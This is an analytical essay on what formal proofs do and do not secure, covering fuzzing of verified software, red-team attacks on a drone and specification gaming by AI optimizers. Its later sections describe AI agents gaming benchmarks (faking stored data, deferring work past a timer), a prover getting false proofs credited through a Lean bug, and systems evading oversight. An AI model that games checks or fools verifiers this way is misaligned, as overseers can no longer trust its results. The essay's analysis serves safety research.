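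Optimizers often resemble this second case. Because they take every shortcut that improves their score, the benefits of ruling out shortcuts one by one add up much as they do for accidents.

### A proof as one layer among several

Some advocates of formal methods for AI security draw a similar conclusion. They argue that a proof removes mismatches between a program and its specification, which leaves an attacker to exploit either the gap between the specification and the world or *side channels*. Side channels are physical effects that the specification does not describe, such as the time or electrical power a computation uses, and they can reveal secrets. Since a proven component can still fail in these ways, these advocates treat it as one layer in a defense that needs several. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, want proofs of every link that a hostile AI could use.

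On this view, formal methods suit components whose purpose people can state exactly, such as a function that decompresses data. They don't suit human values, because any specification of those would contain errors that an optimizer could exploit. Its advocates accept that an extremely capable AI could probably escape from formally verified confinement through a side channel. But they expect AI to become very good at writing proofs before it becomes that capable, so confinement and hardened infrastructure could be useful in the meantime.

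The claim that attackers have only two places left is correct for a proven component if "the world" includes its compiler, its hardware and the proof checker. It does not cover unproven neighbors, such as the reader, or how difficult an attack through either place would be. An attacker can sometimes measure timing over a network, so one method may work against many machines. Measuring a chip's power consumption generally requires equipment near the chip or control of software that already runs on the machine. A proof that leaves only power consumption open may therefore protect a server in a locked building very well but do little for a stolen payment card.

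### Whether proofs can cover the remainder

Engineers can sometimes prove an assumption instead of relying on it. Krentsel and colleagues give the extreme case of an 8-bit adder, where a proof leaves no gap if people only want correct sums. They explain that digital hardware comes fairly close to this, because an instruction set describes exactly what programs may expect of a processor. Such descriptions traditionally leave out timing, which is why the developers of seL4 exclude it from their proof about leaks. Programs have leaked secret keys because some operations took longer for some keys than for others.

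Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026), in *Granite*, extend proof to this omission. They verified a small processor that, like most modern ones, works on several instructions at once and guesses which will come next. Their final theorem covers a program together with the processor that runs it. If the public data stay the same, then for any two secrets and any number of clock cycles n:

> what an observer sees in n cycles with secret 1 = what an observer sees in n cycles with secret 2

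An observer who sees the same thing for every secret cannot learn the secret from the timing, even with a method nobody has thought of yet.

The proof relies on a *leakage contract*, a list of the events that may affect timing. The list includes the memory addresses a program uses, which way it goes at each branch, and whether either number in a multiplication is zero, since some multipliers finish early in that case. To show that secrets can affect timing only through these events, Lau and colleagues compare the processor with an imaginary copy that has dummy values in place of secrets and receives only the information on the list. They prove that the two always have the same timing.

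A second tool examines a program's machine code and accepts it only if no secret can influence an event on the list. Lau and colleagues proved this tool correct too, and used it to check an existing implementation of Salsa20, an encryption method, in less than a second. The combined theorem doesn't depend on the compiler, because the tool examines the compiler's output. It also doesn't depend on the contract being right, because the contract only links the two proofs and does not appear in the final statement.

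The work also showed that the first version of the contract failed to list writes to certain registers that control interrupts. One of these registers holds the address that the processor jumps to when an interrupt occurs, so a secret written there could affect timing. Lau and colleagues could not complete the proof until they added these writes. Earlier researchers had verified software for the same family of processors without accounting for them, because reasoning about software alone had not led them to consider the issue.

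The theorem also depends on an abstract model of memory, the proof checker and about 200 lines of code that translate the design into a standard hardware language. It does not cover power consumption, timing differences within a single clock cycle or attacks by someone with physical access. The processor supports only a small set of instructions, runs one thread at a time and cannot change its own program. Lau and colleagues confirmed that standard tools could turn the design into a layout for a programmable chip, but had not tested it as part of a complete system.

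In the unpacker example, an extension like this raises the number of tries up to which the earlier proofs are useful. Suppose that developers prove the runtime too, and that the next weakness is a hardware fault that one random try in 100 billion triggers. The earlier proofs were worthless against a billion tries, but now the chance of failure is about 1%. If the same attacker could exploit power consumption as easily as the unproven runtime, the extension would achieve almost nothing.

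Krentsel and colleagues expect that as AI agents find and close gaps, the next important gap may become more expensive to find. They are discussing developers, but the same would hold for attackers if the easy gaps are closed first. On the third view, this prospect matters more than whether anyone can ever close the last gap, because a profit-seeking attacker will not look for a gap that costs more to find than it is worth. A government could still look for such a gap, and it could also be the first one that a more capable AI system finds.

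A program can check some assumptions as it runs, so they don't need a proof. The core relies on the reader to pass the true length of each block, but the program could keep its own record of how much memory it set aside and compare the two each time. Krentsel and colleagues suggest such *runtime monitors* for every important assumption that software can observe. A monitor can stop the program or restrict what it may do as soon as an assumption fails, before any visible harm. They warn that monitors derived from the same documents as the program may share its omissions. A monitor also has to react before the attacker finishes, which is easy for a false length and much harder for a stolen key.

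### Weighing one proven claim in a safety case

A safety case for the unpacker might list the core's proof as evidence that strangers cannot take control of a machine. For accidents, an assessor can credit the proof with preventing one failure in 100,000 uses and go on to the next item. For attacks, the credit depends on who is searching and on the rest of the system, so the safety case has to state both. A claim about the two proofs together could read:

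The proofs of the reader and the core reduce an attacker's chance of a takeover from near certainty to about 1% if the attacker can make up to 1 million independent random tries and the runtime fails on fewer than one try in 100 million.

The corresponding claim for the core's proof alone would have to say that it makes no measurable difference to such an attacker.

The condition about the runtime needs its own evidence. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one random try in 100 million, testers would have to run about 300 million random tests without a failure, and the result would not cover guided searches. If hired attackers with the tools and money of a likely opponent searched for a failure and found none, that could be better evidence, but only about opponents no better than the hired team.

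An assessor also needs to allow for the possibility that the proofs rest on a false assumption. If there is a 5% chance that the searcher would find such an assumption, the chance of a takeover rises from 1% to about 6%, and even a perfect runtime would lower it only to 5%. Developers would then gain more from checking the specification, or from adding a layer that doesn't depend on the same assumption, than from proving another component.

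The claim also needs a review date, because the cost of an attack can fall. If the cost of a try halves every year, an attacker who can afford a million tries today will be able to afford 100 million in less than seven years. The chance of a takeover through the runtime would then rise from 1% to 63%, even though the program is the same and its proofs are still valid.

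## Where flaws are found when verified software is searched

The unpacker's failure rates were invented, but people have searched real verified software for flaws with random program generators, fuzzers, manual review, professional hackers and, most recently, an AI agent. None of the searches described here found a proven component violating its specification, but they found dozens of flaws elsewhere, some in less than a day.

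### A night of fuzzing against lean-zip

lean-zip is a real program much like the unpacker. It compresses and decompresses data in the widely used zlib formats and extracts files from ZIP and tar archives. Ten AI agents wrote the program and its proofs in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. One of the main theorems says that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original.

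*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes a test in which a Claude agent attacked the program. The tester removed the theorems and documentation beforehand so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours against six parts of the program, with tools that detect memory errors. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modeled on past attacks against zlib. The fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. The post describes two flaws, both involving the same number.

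No theorems had been proved about lean-zip's archive parser. The parser reads the size of the compressed data recorded in a ZIP file and passes it to the Lean runtime without comparing it with the actual size of the file. If the recorded size is several exabytes, the runtime tries to allocate more memory than the machine has, and the program crashes. An attacker can use this to deny service to other users.

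The second flaw is in the runtime itself. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24, because it needs some space for its own records. But a 64-bit number cannot exceed 2^64 − 1 and starts again from zero. If the file claims the largest possible size, then:

> 24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime allocates 23 bytes and reads the file into them, overwriting the memory beyond. A 156-byte ZIP file can trigger this. The flaw was in every version of Lean 4 up to that month, and a fix was pending when the post appeared.

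Search would be far more likely than chance to expose these flaws. Suppose damage in transit replaces the size with a random 64-bit number. Almost any such number is larger than the machine's memory, so the program will almost certainly crash. The overflow occurs only for the 24 largest values, which have a combined probability of about 1.3 × 10^-18. Even 100 million random values would have less than one chance in 7 billion of including one of them. The search found the flaw in a weekend, presumably because the largest value a field can hold is one of the first that fuzzers and attackers try.

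The search found no memory errors in the verified code, which the post calls remarkable, but it isn't clear that the theorems are the reason. The agent, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the result to Lean's type system. The archive parser's own code had no memory errors either, although nobody had proved anything about it. The theorem about compression and decompression guarantees that the output bytes are correct, while the tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, and a hostile file may have been produced some other way.

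The tester did not run the same search on an unproven program, so there is nothing to compare the result with. Even if all 106 million runs had reached the verified code, the absence of failures would show only that, with 95% confidence, the code fails on fewer than one in 35 million inputs like those the fuzzers generated.

### Random programs against a proven compiler

An earlier search did include unproven programs. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if one compiler's translation gives a different answer from the others, that compiler is probably wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used.

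One of the 11 was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Csmith made it produce wrong code too. In one case CompCert wrongly evaluated −1 as not less than a number that is always 0 or 1. This error and five like it were in the front end, which reads the source program and which the proof did not cover at the time. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to some of the front end.

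Two further bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The model omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert generated instructions that do not exist. The next tool in the chain rejected them, so no faulty program resulted. Yang and colleagues also found a handful of crashes. After the repairs, they tested the version then under development for about six years of processor time and found no more wrong code.

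Csmith is designed to test the middle of a compiler, which rearranges a program to make it faster. In CompCert that part is proven. Yang and colleagues found bugs there in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert, which is good evidence that the proof removed a kind of flaw common elsewhere. But finding and fixing bugs also improved the unproven compilers. Over the versions tested, GCC and LLVM became at least a thousand times less likely to crash on Csmith's programs, and their developers fixed many of the bugs Yang and colleagues reported.

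Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, reviewed everything CompCert's proof assumes and the record of past fixes. Some of the flaws had silently produced wrong programs. An operation that copies a block of memory could generate incorrect code on four families of processors, and CompCert wrote out a rarely used arithmetic instruction with its operands in the wrong order. They explain that such errors survived because few programs use these instructions. The missing size limit also recurred on another processor, where the next tool in the chain again rejected the result.

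Other flaws had done no harm so far. CompCert's description of several processors omitted the fact that certain operations overwrite certain registers. The compiler happened not to keep anything important in those registers, so its output was correct. A developer could have changed the compiler to keep important values there, completed every proof and ended up with a compiler that generates wrong code.

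Monniaux and Boulmé also considered the proof checker, Coq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. They think it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit one by mistake, and assume that they would not do so on purpose. (An AI system that is rewarded for accepted proofs may not deserve the same assumption.)

### Verified systems on unreliable networks

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The rules that keep the servers consistent are hard to implement, and all three systems have machine-checked proofs about them. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for errors in that part of the systems and found none, but they found 16 bugs elsewhere.

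Eleven of the flaws were in the shim layer, the code that connects the proven part to the network and the disk. Chapar's proof assumed that the network delivers every message exactly once, but its shim layer sent messages in a way that could lose or duplicate them. In Verdi, a client could make the server execute a second command by putting a line break inside a request.

Two bugs were in specifications. One was that IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. Fonseca and colleagues switched off the program's protection against repeated requests by changing seven lines, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not regard it as a bug.

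The other three were in the tools around the proof checkers. Because of one, IronFleet's build tool reported that any program had passed if the underlying prover crashed, even a program that asserted a falsehood. Another, a packaging error, made the prover crash.

Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs result from ordinary events, such as a lost message, a server crash or a copy that has fallen behind the others, so a busy system would have run into many of them without anyone searching. The other two result from unusual client requests. Some of the bugs need rarer accidents than others. Verdi crashed if a copy fell about 200 requests behind. After its developers repaired that bug and a related one, Fonseca and colleagues found that a copy more than 500,000 requests behind could crash the server trying to update it. That crash occurred inside code generated from a proven function, but the proof did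 not cover how much memory the function would use.

Fonseca and colleagues point out that the bugs lay in a few hundred lines at the edge of the proven code, a tiny fraction of everything the proofs depend on. That could help testers decide where to look, but the pattern partly reflects the researchers' search, which left out the operating system, the hardware and the core of the proof checkers.

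Fonseca and colleagues also read a year of reports of serious bugs in four unverified systems in everyday use. Only 12 of the 555 bugs were in the part that was proved correct in the three research systems, while 230 were in storage and 160 in management tools. They warn against comparing these totals with the 16 bugs they found in the verified systems, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. Still, proving only the rules for consistency would have prevented at most about 2% of the bugs in these four systems.

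### Mistakes in what the proofs were asked to show

A team can also search a specification directly. For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-examining 169 small proofs about a C library from Amazon Web Services. The proofs use bounded model checking, which checks every possible execution up to a fixed size. The team ran all the proofs through a second tool and most through a third.

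Several specifications were wrong, and some had been wrong for at least two years. One was supposed to detect when a multiplication gives a result too large to store, but stated the condition for addition. It passed because the proof covered only zero and the largest possible number as the first factor, and the mistake makes no difference for those values. Another placed a check behind a condition that required a number to be both smaller and larger than a second number, so the check never ran. A coverage report had shown this, but people seem to have overlooked it.

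Priya and colleagues found the second error with a tool that tests whether each check can be reached. They found others by assuming that a request for memory might fail. They report no new bugs in the library, although their appendix lists one function that breaks a rule of C. The original tool had never examined that function because it analyzed a substitute instead. Priya and colleagues don't know whether the violation causes errors in practice. A false assumption therefore need not lead to a failure. Verification against these specifications would have missed certain mistakes, but as far as anyone knows the programmers had not made them.

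Sorted by the categories used for the unpacker, the flaws in these four searches are distributed as follows:

| Software searched | Specification | Environment model | Trusted base | Unproven code next to the proven part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CompCert (2011) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Three distributed systems | 2 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Amazon library | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The table leaves out CompCert's crashes, for which Yang and colleagues give no exact number. Some entries could be in a different column. The 11 shim-layer bugs, for example, count as errors in the environment model because the proofs assume certain behavior from the shim layer, but the shim layer is also unproven code next to the proven part. The differences between the rows reflect where researchers looked as much as they reflect the software, since those who examined specifications found mostly errors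 in specifications. We therefore can't infer from the table which column an attacker would exploit most often.

### Hackers inside a drone

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid professionals, known as a red team, to break into vehicles protected by verified software. Its HACMS program rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, the red team had already assessed the vehicles when the program began.

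The original quadcopter was easy to hijack. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the red team entered the camera's Linux system over Wi-Fi, exploited a weakness in memory protection, overwrote the encryption keys and replaced the ground station with their own. The rebuilt quadcopter kept the camera in its own partition, separate from the flight controls and the keys, so hackers might still interrupt the camera but could no longer reach the rest. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, a timeline from the group that developed seL4, records that in 2015 the quadcopter carried an untrusted Linux system on top of seL4 for the red team to attack.

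The red team's attacks on the rebuilt helicopter failed, so the organizers gave the team access to the aircraft's camera partition. DARPA reports that the team couldn't break out of the partition, either on the ground or in a later flight with two test pilots at the controls. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation says the team had six weeks with the aircraft. In 2021 DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON. Gernot Heiser (2021), who leads the design of seL4, says the hackers there also failed.

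These accounts come largely from people who funded or built the software, and they omit how many attacks the hackers tried. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* calls the quadcopter's software unhackable, but DARPA (2025) says the program's simulated attacks identified weaknesses. The engineers changed the vehicles' design and programming languages as well as the kernel, so comparing the vehicles before and after doesn't isolate the effect of the proofs.

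Unlike the other searches, the helicopter exercise tested whether damage would spread from unproven software. After the red team's first attacks failed, the organizers gave them access to the unproven camera system, so they did not have to find a flaw in it. The damage stayed there. When damage is contained this way, a proof can be valuable even if the neighboring software is easy to break, as with an isolated reader in the unpacker.

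### Spectre and an assumption known to be false

In January 2018, researchers disclosed a family of processor flaws called Spectre. To save time, a modern processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts on the instructions that would follow. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched stays in a small, fast memory called the cache. An attacker can cause wrong predictions that make the processor fetch different data depending on a secret. By timing later memory accesses, the attacker can work out which data was fetched and use that to infer the secret.

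This did not contradict any of seL4's theorems, because the developers had excluded timing from the proof that secrets do not leak. But an operator who had taken the theorem as a guarantee about real processors would have been wrong, and Spectre showed how much that exclusion could matter.

Spectre shows the largest gap in this section between what a flaw does by chance and what an attacker can do with it. Processors constantly mispredict in ordinary use, and each misprediction leaves traces in the cache, but no secret escapes because nobody is measuring those traces. More ordinary use would not change that, so a record of accidents could never have revealed the danger.

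Spectre is nevertheless poor evidence that proofs drive attackers toward hardware. It affected almost every modern computer, whether or not the software was verified, so researchers had reason to study it regardless of proofs. It also made verification harder in at least one case. Priya and colleagues had to leave out proofs involving the assembly code that the Amazon library uses to protect against this kind of attack, because one of their tools could not handle that code.

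Lau and colleagues used a proof to remove the assumption for the timing of their small processor, but the processors on which people usually run seL4 have no such proof.

### Flaws that turn up while people write the proof

Writing a proof is also a way to search for flaws, because a false theorem cannot be proved. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, reported in 2026 that writing proofs had revealed flaws that Claude Opus 4.8 missed when it reviewed the same material. This is the company's own account of small trials, which it says do not support definite conclusions.

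Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before carrying them out, so they use a balance that is a few blocks old to check whether a sender can pay the transaction fee. To make this safe, the design normally reserves the last 10 coins in each account for fees. Category Labs wanted to prove that the sender of every accepted transaction can still pay the fee when the transaction is carried out, because the whole chain stops if one can't. The proof covers a model of the design and took four person-weeks in 2025.

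It showed that the rule in the design document was too weak. Under that rule, the system would check only the sender's balance after each transaction. But a transaction that Bob sends can activate a program that empties Alice's account, and if Alice's own transaction is next, she can't pay. In a trial in June 2026, Claude missed this flaw but found a different, perhaps subtler one that the company already knew about.

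A later proof about the C++ code revealed that one function read the second of two neighboring blocks of data through a pointer to the first. The language standard forbids this, and a compiler that relies on the standard may produce a program that returns the wrong value. Claude missed that too, even though Category Labs had asked it to look for such violations. Claude did find a flaw in an unrelated function that no proof covered.

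One computer on Monad's test network crashed despite the proof of the model, because the C++ code read balances in a way that the model did not describe. Claude repeatedly failed to find this flaw when given the code and the design document. Category Labs then gave it a formal specification of the function. Claude first wrote a false proof sketch, but it found the flaw when asked explicitly for a counterexample. So a specification can make a search much more effective even without a proof. An attacker who obtains the specification could use it in the same way.

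These results overstate the advantage of proof over review. Category Labs chose some of the flaws because proof work had found them, so proof was bound to succeed on those. A fair comparison would also include flaws that reviewers found and the proofs missed. In one case in the report, an internal review found that the system was cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which the theorem about fees did not rule out. AI review is also improving. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 missed another of the design flaws in an ordinary review and found it only while attempting a proof. Three months later Opus 4.8 found it by review alone.

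### A test for concentration

In each of these cases the flaws lay outside the proofs, but sound proofs would produce that result however people searched. To show that search *concentrates* flaws in the unproven parts, researchers would have to compare how many flaws they find in those parts when the rest of the software is verified and when it isn't.

They could take one piece of unproven code, such as the unpacker's reader, and combine it with a proven core in one version of the program and an unproven core in another. They would search both versions with the same total effort and count the distinct flaws they find in the reader. Some of the searches would choose inputs at random, and others would be guided by feedback or by knowledge of the code. With invented numbers, the possible results might look like this:

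| Flaws found in the reader in 100 hours | Random search | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Core unproven | 5 | 5 |
| Core proven, search does not shift | 5 | 5 |
| Core proven, search shifts to the reader | 5 | 10 |

In the last row, the guided searcher used to divide the 100 hours equally between the core and the reader. It now spends all of them on the reader and finds one flaw every 10 hours, though in practice the later flaws would probably take longer. The searcher found flaws at the same rate per hour spent on the reader before, so a study would miss the shift unless it also counted the hours spent on the core.

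A proof might also lead random search to find more flaws in the unverified code. Yang and colleagues observed that frequent bugs can hide rare ones. If an unproven core crashes on many files, those runs may end before they reach a flaw in the file reader, and a proof that prevents the crashes would expose it. If only guided search found more flaws after the proof, that would suggest that searchers had changed their target. If random search found more too, that would suggest that the core's bugs had been hiding others.

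Searchers can deliberately target unproven code only if they know which parts are proven. The lean-zip tester withheld this information, which was sensible for testing the code but removed one of the main reasons to expect flaws to be concentrated in the unproven parts. A proper test of that expectation would tell half of the guided searchers which parts are proven.

lean-zip already contains most of what such a test needs. Besides its own proven code for decompression, it can call the older C version of zlib, an option that the tester removed. Researchers could keep the archive parser and the runtime the same and switch between the two. Since people have tested zlib heavily for decades, a less thoroughly tested C program might make a better comparison.

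If flaws turn up independently and at a steady rate, researchers would need about five programs to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from five flaws per program to 10. They would need about 24 to detect a rise from one to two, and the lean-zip search found only two flaws in total.

Counting the flaws that a search finds also leaves open how many remain. Category Labs describes a method that biologists use to count frogs in a pond. If two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is:

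> N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If a fuzzer finds 12 flaws in the reader and an AI reviewer finds 10, with four in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they have found 18, so about 12 remain. Category Labs warns that the searches may not be independent. If both tend to find the flaws that are easiest to find, their findings will overlap more than the method assumes, and the estimate will be too low. This matters for verified software because the remaining flaws may be the hardest to find.

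None of the studies in this section made this comparison. A clear result would show whether searchers turn to unproven code, but not whether the proof was worth the resources it took. In a mailing-list discussion of Fonseca and colleagues' study, Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources. The test would need a third version of the program to answer that, one whose developers skip the proof and put the same resources into fuzzing and repairs.

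## Whether AI systems under optimization exploit what a proof leaves out

An AI system that developers reward for fast programs or accepted proofs causes failures only where they raise its score, unlike fuzzers and red teams, which look for failures. It is debatable whether such a system exploits unverified assumptions as much as an attacker does.

### How selection finds an omission

When an AI agent improves a program, the requirements, the environment model and the tests usually stay the same while the program changes. Krentsel and colleagues attribute specification gaming, which they call reward hacking, to this arrangement. Versions with an unwanted behavior tend to survive if the behavior raises the score and neither the requirements nor the environment model rules it out, as with the missing safeguard in the unpacker.

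Under their definition, whether a bug counts as specification gaming depends on why the version containing it survived. A race, for example, is an error that occurs only when two parts of a program run in an unlucky order. A race that the tests miss is an ordinary bug. The same race, even in an identical program, is specification gaming if, to make the program faster, an agent removed the locks that prevented it, and the tests accepted the result because the environment model omits the workload that would expose it.

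An agent that calls a nonexistent software package has also made a false assumption about the environment. Krentsel and colleagues class this as hallucination because nothing rewarded the error. There is no reason to expect such errors to increase as the agent tries more versions.

A single gap is enough for an optimizer to game its objective. Some AI models divide their work among many smaller networks, called experts, and engineers want to spread the load evenly. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimizer that improved its load-balancing score by sending some experts no traffic. The model of the environment was correct, but the objective didn't require every expert to do some of the work.

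A human engineer would probably have avoided this, because people fill such omissions with unwritten knowledge from training and experience. Agents can't be relied on to do the same, and they try versions much faster. Each error message, benchmark score and review comment reveals a little more about what the evaluator rewards, so an agent can approach a shortcut in stages, much as a guided fuzzer finds a four-byte value one byte at a time. Krentsel and colleagues doubt that more AI reviewers would solve this, since reviewers working from the same incomplete documents may overlook the same omissions.

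If this account is right, gaming should be common where breaking an assumption pays and rare elsewhere, however weak the other assumptions are.

### A data store that didn't keep its data

The best-documented example is the program, mentioned earlier, that regenerated a benchmark's values instead of storing them. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes the project that produced it, in which AI agents designed key-value stores. These stores save data under names, called keys, and return it on request. The agents wrote a store from scratch, then repeatedly measured its speed and revised it. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput rose about sixfold. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who looked at the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data.

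The benchmark calculated each test value from its key and a small seed. The agent noticed this, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on request.

The gain came from fitting everything into memory, which is much faster than disk. The project's main experiments used 250 million keys with 100-byte values. If this run was the same size, the values would have taken 25 gigabytes, but the seeds would have taken only 4 and fit within the smallest memory budget in those experiments, which was 8 gigabytes.

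Krentsel and colleagues trace the failure to two gaps. The requirement gap was the unstated need to preserve whatever data users supply, and the model gap was the benchmark's use of predictable values. They therefore conclude that a proof would have closed neither gap.

If the theorem covered only the benchmark's values, a proof would succeed without revealing the failure, because the agent's program does return the right answer for all of them. But an engineer would normally state the theorem for every possible value, and then no proof exists. There are 2^800 possible values of 100 bytes and only 2^128 possible seeds, so nearly all values have no seed that could reproduce them. The sample requirements that Liu and colleagues print already include the rule that a read must return the last value written. If that rule is taken to cover all values, it was adequate and the tests failed to enforce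 it, so the failure belongs to the evaluation gap, which a sound proof does close. How much a proof would have helped therefore depends on whether its author limited the theorem to the benchmark's values.

Liu and colleagues list nine shortcuts from four runs of their system. They didn't attempt any proofs, but we can ask which shortcuts a proof would have excluded if it showed that every read returns the last value written, for all keys, all values and all possible timings of the threads:

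| What the agent did | Result | Excluded by such a proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Identified keys by a 32-bit summary and never checked the full key | 0.06% of results wrong | Yes |
| Let one thread write into another's memory | 0.06% of reads mixed old and new data | Yes |
| Overwrote values without changing their version marker | 3 faulty reads in 675 million | Yes |
| Used the key itself as the storage position | 17% more throughput | Yes |
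| Kept one bit per key and made up the value on request | 37 times the throughput | Yes |
| Kept 16 bytes per key and recalculated the value | Much less disk traffic | Yes |
| Gave the rival program a different limit on value size | A false gain of 85% | No |
| Took every measurement in one favorable warm-up period | A false gain of 2.1% | No |
| Changed a setting on the host computer and left it that way | 24 gigabytes of memory unavailable to other programs | No |

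By this count, a proof would have ruled out six of the nine. The other three concern how the agent measured the program or what it did to the computer, and a theorem about reads covers neither.

The third shortcut shows how little tests can do against rare errors of this kind. Ten reviews of the code missed it. At three faulty reads in 675 million, a test of 10 million reads would have about a 4% chance of exposing it. A proof doesn't depend on how rare an error is, which is the main argument for the view that search makes proven parts more valuable. (Proving such a theorem about a fast program with many threads would be hard, and the nine cases are those that somebody noticed.)

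Liu and colleagues use an *auditor*, another AI agent that looks for shortcuts and writes new tests to block them. For comparison, they ran Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, without the auditor or their other additions. It gamed at least four of the 18 workloads. In one, it postponed part of its work until after the timer had stopped.

The stores that passed the auditor's checks still had faults outside the 30-second benchmark. None of them reclaimed disk space. Several shut themselves down once they reached a fixed size, and one silently overwrote old keys. Another stopped saving new data if it had to look in more than 64 places for a free slot, which was described as extremely rare in a code comment. A theorem about reads would have ruled out the data loss, because theorems normally cover runs of any length. It wouldn't have ruled out long pauses while the store saves its state, because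 nobody had specified a limit on them. Liu and colleagues think testing may not be enough where skipping a rare, slow step that no test exercises improves the score, and that some form of verification is probably necessary there.

### Other learning systems

Coding agents are a recent example of behavior that researchers have seen in many kinds of AI. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior, 16 of them new and told by the scientists involved. It distinguishes systems that gamed a training signal from systems that broke the constraints of their training environment in ways the developers had thought impossible.

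One system that played video games sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game, which made it look successful. Language models have manipulated a labeling system to make their performance look better than it was. A system that learned to handle physical objects found a way around human oversight. In the first two cases, the measure of success omitted something people wanted, which resembles a requirement gap.

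The broken constraints matter more for proofs, because developers who believe that a simulator or a safeguard makes some action impossible are likely to write that belief into the environment model, and a theorem about that model will then depend on it. However, none of these three accounts involves a proof. Dharna and colleagues also chose their cases for being surprising, so the collection shows that such behavior occurs in many fields but not how often.

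### Provers that earn credit for accepted proofs

Developers also use proof checkers as evaluators when they train *provers*, AI systems that write formal proofs. They reward a prover when the checker accepts its proof, so the prover can get reward by exploiting a false assumption in the checker or the theorem.

In January 2026 some engineers who work with proof assistants argued that these tools were designed for honest users who make mistakes, not to resist adversaries. A prover can add an axiom that makes the theorem easy, and the person who receives the proof may not notice. Some tools deliberately let users bypass their checks. In the proof assistant ACL2, users can open a section where the tool accepts whatever they write without checking it, and use it to "prove" that 1 + 1 = 3. Other tools have bugs that allow a proof of a false statement, from which anything follows. At the time,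 the public bug list for the proof assistant Agda had 74 closed reports of such proofs and nine open ones.

One reply was that this reflects neglect rather than a basic difficulty. Lean runs arbitrary code while it processes a file, so a hostile file could interfere with the check. But Lean's *kernel*, the small program that checks finished proofs, had no known holes, and developers can repair the software around it. On this view, proof assistants are still much closer to resisting an adversary than anything else available for training an AI system. The reply included a suggestion to write the theorem statement with as little AI help as possible, so that any errors in it are likely to be random rather than selected by a search.

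Lean's community has since released *comparator*, a tool for checking untrusted proofs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026), it allows only a conservative set of axioms and forbids potentially unsafe commands. One such command, `native_decide`, runs a calculation as compiled code and accepts the answer. A proof that uses it depends on the correctness of the whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of false statements.

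DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the clearest case of a prover that gained credit through a bug. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three of its claimed proofs that Lean never checked, one for a problem in the miniF2F benchmark and two for problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model wrote both Putnam proofs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), which argues for auditing proofs at the kernel level, notes that the model's own developers had reported the problem.

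The bug required two errors at once. A Lean command called `apply?`, which searches the library for a useful result, could fill a hole in a proof with a placeholder without recording an error. Normally Lean warns about placeholders when it adds the finished theorem to its records. But if the proof also contained a certain kind of type error, Lean stopped before that step without reporting a warning or an error, and the theorem never reached the kernel. In both Putnam proofs, the model triggered the second error by using cardinals, which mathematicians use to compare the sizes of infinite sets. A person would have had little reason to use cardinals in either problem, since one is about a block of ones in a finite matrix and the other asks for the number of pairs of polynomials that satisfy an equation.

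Lean's developers fixed the bug in version 4.20.0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Three proofs are too few to support such a general claim. They also don't show whether the model learned to exploit the bug in training or came across it a few times by luck. The case does support the reply about the kernel, because the kernel didn't accept anything false. The failure was in the trusted base around it, where software treated the absence of an error message as a proof. Forbidding unsafe commands may not be enough to prevent this, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite the same bug as an example of a problem that comparator doesn't address.

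### Theorems that are easier than they look

A prover can succeed by proving a misstated theorem, even if the proof checker has no bugs. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, worked without human help to solve a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, one of many questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had meant to ask, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. The proof was valid, and the kernel that checked it worked correctly.

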